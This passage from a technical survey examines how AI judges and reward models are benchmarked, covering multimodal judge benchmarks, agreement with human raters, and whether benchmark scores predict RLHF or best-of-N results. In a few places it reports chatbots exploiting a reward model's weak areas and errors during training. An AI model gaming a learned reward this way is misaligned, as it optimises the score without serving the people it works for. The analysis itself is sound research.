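Cai and colleagues separated these two causes with 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time when asked directly. The judges rejected 84% of wrong answers to these questions when the answers came without explanations, and 77% when they came with persuasive ones. Being able to answer a question therefore protects a judge somewhat, but a well-argued wrong answer can still change its verdict.

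## How well do judges compare generated images and mixed text and images?

A judge comparing images has to find the errors inside them. One prompt asks for a green road sign that points to an airport, a museum and other places. In one of the two images, some words are on the wrong panel and "museum" is misspelled as "MUSEM". The annotators preferred the other image, but GPT-4o chose the one with the errors, on the grounds that its sky was more pleasing.

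The example comes from *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), which Meta released in December 2025. The first Multimodal RewardBench contained only written answers, but MMRB2 also covers generated images and answers that mix text with images.

### Four tasks and two ways of making pairs

MMRB2 has 1,000 preference pairs for each of four tasks. In text-to-image, a model draws a picture from a description. In image editing, it changes or combines up to three existing images. In interleaved generation, it produces a sequence of text and images, such as an illustrated story or a guide. Multimodal reasoning consists of puzzles and spatial questions about images, and some answers include sketches the model made while working on the problem.

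Most prompts come from the test sets of existing benchmarks. Hu and colleagues added 114 edits with a lot of lettering and 178 that combine several images. The answers come from 23 models and agents. The agents are language models that can write code and call an image generator. The team built them because even strong image models often failed at the harder tasks, for instance by producing the wrong number of images.

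For the three generation tasks, three professional annotators compared each pair of answers without knowing which models had produced them. They chose from six options, ranging from one answer being significantly better to the other being so, with two "unsure" options in the middle. Ratings of 1 and 2 count as a preference for one answer, 3 and 4 as a tie, and higher ratings as a preference for the other. The paper calls this a seven-point scale, but the way it converts ratings fits six points better.

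Hu and colleagues dropped a pair of answers if its ratings were more than four points apart, if the average fell between 3 and 4, or if most annotators called a tie. On a six-point scale, the first rule removes a pair only when one annotator gave a 1 and another gave a 6. Ratings of 2, 6 and 6 pass all three rules, even though one annotator disagreed with the other two about which answer was better. Of the about 5,900 pairs sent to annotators, 3,000 remained in the final benchmark.

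The team made the reasoning pairs differently. Three annotators checked each answer separately, and all three had to find the chosen answer correct and its reasoning free of major errors. The rejected answer is wrong in 676 pairs. In the other 324, it reaches the right result through reasoning that all three annotators considered seriously flawed.

### Scores by task

Each generative judge sees every pair in both orders. The published percentages imply that the two verdicts count separately. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's 80.1% on a group of 93 pairs corresponds to 74.5 correct. A judge therefore gets half a point for a pair if its verdict changes with the order, and random guessing scores 50% on average. JudgeBench gives no credit for contradictory verdicts, so it would give the same judge a lower score.

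| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 53.0 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.9 |

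With 1,000 pairs, a score of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.7 points. The judges differ most on reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro scores 9.3 points higher than GPT-5 and GPT-4o scores close to chance.

Accuracy also varies widely within a task. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 84.6% of text-heavy edits but only 68.5% of those that combine several images. A misspelled word is clearly wrong, but a judge comparing combined images may have to weigh many small faults against one another.

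Accuracy also depends on whether both answers came from the same model. On text-to-image, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from two different models and 70.4% of pairs from the same model. Two answers from one model tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses, which makes them harder to compare. Best-of-N sampling usually compares answers from one model, so the same-model figure is the better guide to accuracy there. However, Hu and colleagues report a strong correlation between MMRB2 scores and best-of-N results.

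On the reasoning task, judges tended to favour answers with images. When only one answer had images, GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time if that answer was better and 38.9% of the time if the text-only answer was better. The equivalent gap for Gemini 3 Pro was 16 points (the paper reports 17.9, but only for pairs in which both results are correct). The benchmark has 144 pairs in which the answer with images is better and 153 in which the text-only answer is better, so the preference's effects on accuracy largely cancel out in the total score.

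The images may not be the whole cause, because many of the illustrated answers come from agents built on o3 and GPT-5, while some text-only answers come from weaker models such as GPT-4o. A judge could have learned to prefer the way stronger models write. Adding an uninformative sketch to the text-only answers would show whether a picture alone changes the verdict.

Specialised reward models for images did worse than the best general models. On text-to-image tasks, ImageReward scored 54.0%, PickScore 58.6% and the newer HPSv3 60.2%. Hu and colleagues say the likely reason is that several of these models were trained on images from older generators, which had different faults. Training on human preferences still helped. EditReward scored 67.2% on single-image edits, compared with 57.8% for the general model it was built from.

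A majority vote over nine repeated verdicts raised Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 71.3% to 72.5% on a sample of 1,200 pairs and didn't help the Qwen3-VL models, so most of the errors on these pairs are probably systematic.

### How selection affects the gap between judges and people

Hu and colleagues compare the judges' scores with a figure of more than 90% for humans. Two selection steps shaped that comparison.

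Before the annotators saw any of the generation pairs, nine AI judges compared each pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts per pair. The team discarded a pair if at least 90% of its verdicts (17 or more) favoured the same answer.

Suppose that a collection has 400 easy pairs, on which a judge is right 98% of the time, and 600 hard pairs, on which it is right 70% of the time. Its accuracy on the whole collection is

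$$\frac{400 \times 0.98 + 600 \times 0.70}{1000} = 81.2\%.$$

If the benchmark's makers remove the easy pairs, the judge's score drops to 70%, even though the judge hasn't changed. It would still err on fewer than one pair in five on the original mix.

The stated reason for the filter is that easy pairs show little about how judges differ, so annotators' time is better spent on the others. This reasoning makes sense if the goal is to rank judges. If a second judge is also right on 98% of the easy pairs but on 64% of the hard ones, it scores 77.6% on the full collection. The two judges are then 3.6 points apart, compared with six on the hard pairs alone, so the full collection would separate them less reliably than the same number of hard pairs.

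The filter also removes some pairs that the judges get wrong, because it measures only whether they agree and ran before anyone knew which answer people preferred. If nearly all nine judges favoured an attractive image with a fault that people would have noticed, the filter removed that pair too. In the example, the judge is 98% accurate on the easy pairs and gets eight of them wrong, but the filtered benchmark contains none of those eight. MMRB2 therefore can't be used to measure how often current judges share the same mistake on the generation tasks.

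The number of pairs the filter removed depends on the panel. If two of the nine judges always picked the first answer, each would cast one vote for each side, and no pair could reach 90%. The panel included small models such as Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored close to 50% on the finished benchmark. Hu and colleagues argue that the varied panel and high threshold ensure that the filter removes only near-trivial pairs. Strong position bias in the weaker judges would make it remove even fewer.

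The panel included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, so removing pairs on which the panel agreed may lower the first two models' scores slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro's. This can't explain most of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5, because the lead is largest on reasoning, where the pairs were built from the annotators' checks instead of the panel's judgments.

The human figure has a different problem, since it is the agreement among the annotators who made the labels. They agreed on 95.6% of the remaining pairs, but those pairs were kept partly because the annotators agreed on them. The company that supplied the annotators had also already reviewed disagreements and corrected some judgements. The paper describes no separate test in which new people judged the finished pairs.

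Filtering examples by annotator agreement raises the measured agreement, as with the HelpSteer collections. Annotators can also match a label because their own vote helped set it. If three people choose between two answers by tossing coins, each matches the majority 75% of the time, although any two agree only half the time.

Removing contested pairs also raises judges' scores. *RubricRM* (2026), which introduces a reward model for generated and edited images, reports results on GenAI-Bench, an older image benchmark, and on a cleaned subset with more certain labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.9% on the original and 84.8% on the subset. On MMRB2, removing contested pairs would raise the judges' scores while the other filtering step lowers them, but removing contested pairs can only raise the human score. The published gap of 15 to 20 points between Gemini 3 Pro and people could therefore overstate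 or understate the gap on ordinary pairs. To measure that gap, new annotators and the judges would have to compare the same unfiltered pairs.

### Later scores on MMRB2

A newer model can score lower than an older one if the two are tested differently. *VIEScore2* (2026) had GPT-5.6-terra, a successor to GPT-5, rate each image separately and then compared the ratings. The model scored 61.4% on text-to-image and 61.9% on editing, 9 and 12 points below what GPT-5 scored when it compared images directly.

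Much of the shortfall comes from pairs on which GPT-5.6-terra didn't pick a winner. It gave equal ratings or unreadable output on 344 text-to-image pairs and 391 editing pairs, each of which counts as half a point. When it did pick a winner, it was right about 67% of the time on text-to-image pairs and about 70% on editing pairs. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-5's either, because the pairs a judge can decide are probably easier than the rest.

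*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compares two ways of using the same 32-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 64.6% over the four tasks as a generative judge and 59.9% as a scalar reward model. This suggests that seeing both answers together helps on these pairs, although the two versions also differ in how they reach a verdict.

Training on preference pairs can improve a judge that rates images one at a time. In *Think Before You Score* (2026), this training raised a reward model's editing score on MMRB2 from 53.0% to 58.2%. The paper's nine-billion-parameter model also beat GPT-4.1 on text-to-image.

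Some recent figures are probably not new measurements. *RubricRM* lists 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on text-to-image, and *Think Before You Score* lists 74.9% for the same model on editing. Both figures are identical to those Hu and colleagues published for Gemini 3 Pro, so they are weak evidence about whether the newer version is a better judge.

### MJ1, a judge trained to be consistent

A much smaller model has the highest average on MMRB2 in these papers. In March 2026, Kumar, Feng and Tang reported in *MJ1* that training had raised the average of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B from 58.5% to 77.0%. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only three billion for each token.

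MJ1 works through five steps before it gives a verdict. It describes the images, lists each answer's claims, checks the claims against its descriptions, compares the answers on set criteria, and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10, with no ties allowed. It describes the images first because earlier work found that vision-language models pay less attention to an image as they write more text. The later steps can then refer to the written descriptions.

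The model first learned from examples of such reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each attempt with

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{cons}}.$$

The first term gives up to 0.2 for following the required format. The second gives 1 if the verdict matches the label. For the third, the software swaps the two answers, along with every reference to them in the model's descriptions and checks. The model then repeats only the last two steps and earns another point if it still prefers the same answer.

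As described, this reward gives consistency the same weight as correctness. A correct verdict that changes with the order receives up to 1.2, and so does a wrong verdict that stays the same. Kumar and colleagues took the idea from J1, a judge of written answers that received its consistency reward only if it was right in both orders. The swap also tests only part of the process, because the model keeps its original descriptions of the images. It could still describe them differently if it read the whole comparison in reverse order.

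Before the team added this reward, the model chose the first answer about twice as often as the second in training, although the labels were balanced. Afterwards, it chose them almost equally often, but an even split does not rule out verdicts that change when the answers are swapped.

| Task | Base model | MJ1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | 60.0 | 80.2 | 74.4 |
| Editing | 59.5 | 78.1 | 74.9 |
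| Interleaved | 57.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Reasoning | 57.3 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| Average | 58.5 | 77.0 | 76.3 |

MJ1 improved on its base model by 16 to 20 points in every task. Its average lead over Gemini 3 Pro is only 0.7 points, which is smaller than the interval of about ±1.3 points on each average. MJ1 was better than Gemini 3 Pro at text-to-image and editing but worse at the other two tasks. Its training data included 12,000 text-to-image pairs, 38,000 edits and 20,000 reasoning items but no interleaved answers, which may explain why it is weakest on the interleaved task.

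It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the consistency reward, because the paper has no version of MJ1 trained without it. The five-step prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on 500 editing pairs and from 53.4% to 55.1% on 500 reasoning pairs. The remaining gain could come from the reward for correct verdicts, the training examples, the consistency reward or a combination.

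In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave the untrained model the right images, images from other items or a blank grey square. Its verdicts were most consistent when it was given the right images and least consistent when it was given images from other items. Consistency therefore depends partly on whether the images fit the text. The experiment doesn't show whether training on the reward made the model attend more closely to the images.

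Overlap between the training and test data may also contribute to high scores, and the paper doesn't report checking for it. One of MJ1's training sources is RLAIF-V, and *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found 326 pairs from that collection in VL-RewardBench, a different benchmark. Models trained on RLAIF-V scored about 80% on those pairs, compared with 60 to 64% for models that had never seen them, but had no lead on the other pairs. The same problem is less likely with MMRB2 because Hu and colleagues generated new answers for it.

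### Audio, video and 3D objects

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of output. Its benchmark, Omni-RewardBench, has 3,725 pairs in nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each pair comes with a written criterion, and three doctoral students decided which answer met it better or whether the two were equal. The team discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid and another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. Like MMRB2, the benchmark therefore leaves out many cases on which people disagree.

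When judges could also declare a tie, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest among existing models, at 66.5%, and the open model Gemma 3 27B scored 65.1%. Guessing evenly among the three verdicts would score 33%. Judges did especially poorly on generated audio, 3D objects and edited images.

In the audio and 3D tests, all the generated sounds come from one system, Tango, and all the 3D objects, which judges see as pictures taken from several angles, come from another. A low score may therefore reflect how hard it is to tell apart two attempts by the same generator. The scores are also weak evidence of how well judges assess music, speech or the output of newer systems.

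Jin and colleagues also trained a reward model that scored 65.4% with ties and 73.7% without them. Its 317,000 training items cover text, images and video but no generated audio or 3D objects. The training data include 50,000 pairs from HPDv2, a collection that also supplied images for the benchmark, so the text-to-image part may be easier for this model than for others.

Chan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on a different benchmark, also called *Omni-RewardBench*, which covers text, audio and visual material and uses labels that software produced and people verified. They describe three common failures: judges misperceive the material, let one medium such as text dominate the verdict, or fail to combine information from several media. An "Omni-RewardBench" score is hard to interpret unless the source identifies which of the two benchmarks it used.

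### Comparing judges' marks with people's

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely a judge's scores follow people's scores on ordinary work, which selected pairs don't show. AI agents completed office tasks taken from real sessions at a company, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the results. It read text directly and viewed slides, web pages, spreadsheets and similar files as screenshots or page images. People scored 24 text results and 24 visual ones for comparison.

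| | Text | Visual |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the judge and people | 0.790 | −0.259 |
| Average difference between their marks | 0.134 | 0.303 |
| Mean mark from people | 0.476 | 0.666 |
| Mean mark from the judge | 0.504 | 0.492 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two raters put the items in the same order, 0 means that their orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. The judge's ranking of text was close to the human one. It gave visual work lower marks than people did, and its ranking tended slightly towards the reverse of theirs.

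With only 24 items, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.56 to 0.91 for text and −0.6 to 0.2 for visual work. The negative sign could be due to chance, but the intervals don't overlap, so the judge very probably followed human opinion less well on visual work. The paper doesn't report how well two people agreed on the same files. If people also disagreed about what makes a good slide, the judge's weaker agreement with them is partly due to the task.

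Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed much better with each other, with a correlation of 0.866 between their scores on 1,428 visual results. Zhong and colleagues obtained the two figures from different sets of items, and correlations tend to be higher when a set includes both very good and very bad work. Even so, high agreement between two models is no substitute for a comparison with people.

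*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026), a benchmark for models that answer with several kinds of media, includes a larger comparison. Three language models with access to image, audio and video generators produced 1,499 outputs. Gemini 3 Flash marked each output against a list of criteria, and human annotators who had not seen the list decided whether each output was correct.

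| Output | Scott's pi | Agreement (%) | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.45 | 73.6 | 284 |
| Text | 0.34 | 70.9 | 519 |
| Video | 0.31 | 74.4 | 281 |
| Image | 0.28 | 66.5 | 415 |
| All | 0.41 | 70.8 | 1,499 |

Video has the highest raw agreement but a lower pi than audio. Together, these figures imply that about three-quarters of the verdicts on videos were the same, which makes chance agreement more likely.

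The overall pi of 0.41 is higher than the value for every type of output except audio. The average over the four types, weighted by the number of outputs of each type, is only 0.34. Part of the overall agreement must come from the judge and the people both finding some types better than others. The 0.28 for images is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know which of several images is acceptable.

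The judge counted an output as correct only if it met every criterion. Accepting outputs that met most criteria raised agreement to 73.2% at best, so the strict rule explains little of the disagreement. Patel and colleagues examined a small sample of disagreements by hand. When the judge accepted an output that people rejected, the request was usually to edit an image or video, and the result differed too much from the original. The judge had access to the original, so it either missed the changes or gave them too little weight.

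These figures reflect differences in how the annotators and the judge worked, as well as the judge's errors. The annotators could see the whole response and used their own standards, while the judge saw one part at a time and followed a list of criteria that sometimes didn't cover every good answer. Gemini 3 Flash was the only judge, and Google models had generated all the images, audio and video, so it may have favoured work from related models. Having some of the annotators use the same criteria would separate the judge's mistakes from faults in the list.

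## Does a higher score predict better results in use?

A developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark score assumes that a higher-scoring model will train a better chatbot or select better answers. Testing this assumption is expensive, so most experiments use simulations or small groups of reward models.

### Chatbots trained with nine reward models

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports the only one of these experiments in which people judged the trained chatbots. The paper introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark that contains LMArena's crowd votes on answers from 20 leading chatbots of the time.

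PPE also has 2,555 prompts from five automatically checked tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from the same chatbot, and the team mostly dropped prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. Its measures include pairwise accuracy and how often the reward model's top choice is correct as the number of answers grows from one to 32. If that share falls, the reward model is overrating some wrong answers, which are more likely to appear in a larger set.

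To see which measures predict results in use, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with nine reward models that had done well on RewardBench. Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and the team paired the highest-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with a lower-ranked one. The team then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. In September 2024, visitors to LMArena's website cast 12,190 votes on the copies and three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which model had written which answer.

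| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on PPE's checkable tasks (%) | Arena score of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 61 | 1189 |
| *None (the original chatbot)* | | *1178* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 1173 |
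| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61 | 1172 |

The Arena scores have 95% intervals of about ±10 points. On the usual scale for such scores, Athene-RM-70B's 38-point lead over the original chatbot corresponds to winning about 55% of direct comparisons. Four reward models brought no measurable improvement, including the Skywork model that had just ranked first on RewardBench. Four of the paper's authors had also worked on Athene, although the blind voting limits the effect of any bias.

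Pairwise accuracy on the crowd votes predicted the Arena scores best. Measures of whether a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots in the right order barely predicted them. A reward model can misjudge many individual pairs and still get the order right when its judgments are averaged over many votes, but DPO trains on individual pairs. A reward model's results in its weaker categories also predicted the Arena scores better than its average result did, which the paper attributes to chatbots exploiting any weak area during training.

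The paper reports a correlation of 0.77 between its evaluations and the Arena results. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared dozens of combinations of measures and topics. With nine models, even an unrelated measure would show a correlation beyond ±0.67 about 5% of the time, so the highest correlation among so many combinations is likely to overstate the true relationship. For the checkable tasks in the table, the correlation is about 0.6 with all nine models and 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B.

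For RewardBench, the correlation with the Arena scores was negative. All nine reward models came from near the top of the leaderboard, where score differences are small, so this doesn't show that a low RewardBench score is a good sign. The comparison also favours PPE, because its votes and most of the training prompts came from the same pool, and visitors to the same website judged the chatbots. RewardBench gives much of its weight to refusals and faulty code, which such votes may hardly reflect. When the team adjusted the Arena scores for style, PPE's crowd votes predicted them slightly less well, while its checkable tasks predicted them as well as before.

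### A simulation with a known true reward

People's true preferences are unknown, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, let one reward model stand in for them. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each of the ten in turn served as the true reward, and the other nine served as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each, they measured how much of the possible improvement survived:

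$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised with the substitute and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised with the true reward. If optimising with the true reward raises $J$ from 2 to 5, but optimising with the substitute raises it only to 4, the ratio is 0.67.

Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs correlated with this ratio at 0.75 in best-of-N sampling. With PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, the correlation was 0.64, so accuracy accounted for about 41% of the variation in results. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

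Wen and colleagues also looked for ways to make the test more predictive. Using answers written by the policy itself didn't consistently help, and the quality of the paired answers mattered more. PPO results were easier to predict from pairs of a very good and a middling answer, and best-of-N results from pairs of a middling and a poor one. PPO changes the policy more than best-of-N does, so the reward model has to judge better answers as training goes on. Including more answers per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same labelling budget, which supports RewardBench 2's choice of four answers over two.

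Testing reward models on the topic they would be used for improved prediction only for best-of-N sampling. Their accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results on the same subject, but at only 0.15 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO training.

The simulated reward models differ only in how many random labelling errors they learned from. Real ones also differ in their base models and in systematic biases, such as scoring long answers higher, so accuracy may predict their results less well. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten models, so they provide less evidence than 90 separate experiments would.

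### RewardBench 2 and its two experiments

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in both uses. For best-of-N sampling, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early version of Ai2's chatbot, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87.

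Scores in the Factuality domain correlated most strongly with the results, and Math scores predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, but none of the seven tests directly measures the skills those domains cover. The team deliberately chose a fairly weak chatbot because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference. The 0.87 correlation may therefore not hold for stronger chatbots.

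The RLHF experiment gave a less favourable result. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tulu chatbot with each of 17 reward models, then averaged its scores on nine tests. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Chatbot after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
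| Built on Tulu, deliberately damaged | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Built on Tulu, other training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the top row, a gap of almost 19 points on RewardBench 2 made practically no difference to the trained chatbot. The lowest-scoring reward model produced a chatbot with 60.2 points, and the highest-scoring one produced a chatbot with 59.8. Malik and colleagues reported the best version of each chatbot from several training settings, which probably narrowed the differences. Different tests might also have distinguished the chatbots better.

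The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking among 16 answers. But when used to train the chatbot with PPO, they did worse than all the others except the damaged ones. The best of them on RewardBench 2 raised the chatbot's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. The experiment included no reward models from other families, because PPO is harder to run when the reward model and the chatbot divide text into tokens differently.

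Across all 17 runs, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is about 0.7. Without the reward model that scored 6.1, it falls to about 0.2. Developers can therefore use the benchmark to spot a very bad reward model, but in this experiment they couldn't have used it to pick the best one. Malik and colleagues advise developers who use PPO to apply a high-scoring reward model's data and training method to their own base model, instead of using the finished reward model.

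### Why good selectors can be poor teachers

In best-of-N sampling, only the top answer counts, but in RLHF the scores also determine how strongly each answer changes the policy. Razin and colleagues measure how far the scores are spread over the answers that the policy is likely to write:

$$V(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right].$$

They prove that if $\bar{V}$ is the average of this variance over the training prompts at the start, the time $t$ needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount satisfies

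$$t \geq C\,\bar{V}^{-1/3}.$$

The factor $C$ depends on the size of the increase, the penalty for moving away from the original policy, the maximum length of an answer and the policy's network. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own score. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a large variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

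The simplest kind of policy has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each answer, which sets how probable the answer is. At the start of training, the slope that the algorithm follows is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\left(r(y) - \bar{r}\right),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average score. An answer becomes more probable only to the extent that it scores above this average.

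Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C equally often and almost never writes D. The true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D.

| Answer | Probability | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| D | almost 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Model 1 ranks all six pairs correctly. Model 2 reverses B and C, so its accuracy is 83%. After one training step of size 1, the probability of A rises from 33.3% to 33.4% with model 1 and to 40.7% with model 2. The rise is small with model 1 because it gives nearly the same score to every answer except one that the policy hardly ever writes. Model 1 is still the better choice for best-of-N sampling. If the sample contains only B and C, model 1 correctly picks B, while model 2 picks C.

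In the experiment with a compressed copy of ArmoRM, the copy's scores had a variance of 0.11 over the policy's answers, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training data, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. Its correlation with the average of the two was highest, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, including the copy, which was deliberately given a small variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't typical. The less accurate models can also lose their advantage with longer training. True reward stopped rising sooner with them and could fall as the policy learned to exploit their errors.

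The variance depends on the language model being trained as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several small language models. The best reward model differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the largest variance and produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. A small variance might also explain why training with the reward models built on Llama Instruct improved Tulu so little. Measuring how widely their scores varied over Tulu's answers would test this.

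Some wrong rankings also do more harm than others. In the example, model 2's mistake about B and C hardly matters because both lose probability to A. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors are harmless or even helpful in RLHF, and proposes versions of accuracy that weight each error by its expected harm. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

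### Measuring only the answers a reward model ranks highest

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, propose a measure called RETA that looks only at a reward model's favourites. For each prompt, a chatbot writes many answers, and a trusted judge marks them all. The reward model then ranks them, and RETA compares the average mark of its top share $\eta$ with the average mark of all the answers:

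$$\text{RETA}(\eta) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\text{average mark of the top share } \eta \text{ for prompt } q}{\text{average mark of all answers for prompt } q},$$

where $Q$ is the set of prompts. If all the answers average 6.0 and the reward model's top quarter averages 6.6, the result for that prompt is 1.10. A reward model that ranks at random gets 1. Dividing by the average keeps prompts that receive high marks from dominating the result.

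For the test, Llama 2 7B Chat generated 256 answers to each of 100 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers, which cost about $200. Anyone can reuse these scores to test another reward model without paying for new ones.

| Reward model | Accuracy on Anthropic's test pairs (%) | RETA for the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by GPT-4's own marks | 100 | 1.184 |
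| Starling-7B | 70.6 | 1.063 |
| DeBERTa-0.3B | 71.7 | 1.061 |
| RAFT-3B | 83.3 | 1.036 |

RAFT-3B had by far the highest accuracy of the ten reward models but the second-lowest RETA. It achieved 20% of the possible gain over random ranking, compared with 34% for Starling. Its developers had trained it for the Anthropic data, and Chen and colleagues suspect that test pairs had leaked into its training set. It may also have learned to judge the older answers in that data but not Llama 2's.

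Chen and colleagues chose RETA over a best-of-N test because the quality of a reward model's top-ranked response varied too much, and could differ considerably from that of the second-ranked response. Averaging over the top quarter of responses is more stable, but it can hide errors at the very top. DeBERTa-0.3B, for example, did almost as well as Starling on the top quarter but got worse as the selection narrowed. Small values of $\eta$ are therefore more relevant to a developer who plans to use only the top-ranked response, although the results there are noisier.

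RETA depends heavily on the judge that supplies the marks. Chen and colleagues checked it by having GPT-4 compare the selected answers with its own, so a bias in GPT-4 could affect both the measure and the check. They left it to later work to determine whether RETA predicts RLHF results.

### Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

The choice of benchmark matters less if benchmarks rank reward models in nearly the same order, but studies disagree on whether they do. Malik and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 between RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the correlations between seven benchmarks as weak, and reports that a rise from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench brought no consistent gain on the others. For example, an older Skywork model scores higher than OffsetBias on RewardBench (93.1% versus 89.0%) but lower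 on RM-Bench (64.7% versus 71.3%).

The choice of reward models accounts for much of the difference. Malik and colleagues used the 17 from their PPO experiment, including the three damaged ones. Two of the damaged models do badly on every benchmark, and the third does badly on all but PPE's crowd votes. The table shows how two of the correlations change when the damaged models are left out. The last column is calculated from the scores that *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists for eight leading open reward models that predate the V2 series.

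| Correlation with RewardBench 2 | All 17 | Without the 3 damaged ones | 8 leading open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| PPE's crowd votes | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.80 |

The last column covers only eight reward models, so the 95% interval around a correlation near zero is about ±0.7, too wide to establish which benchmarks agree. The column does show that the very high correlations don't necessarily hold for leading models, which are the ones developers usually choose between.

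Benchmarks can also agree because they share material, as RM-Bench reuses prompts from RewardBench. Even when benchmarks agree, their scores can mislead a developer about how well a reward model will work in training. In the PPO experiment, the three reward models built on Llama Instruct scored highest on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and PPE's checkable tasks, but they produced the worst chatbots apart from those trained with the damaged reward models.
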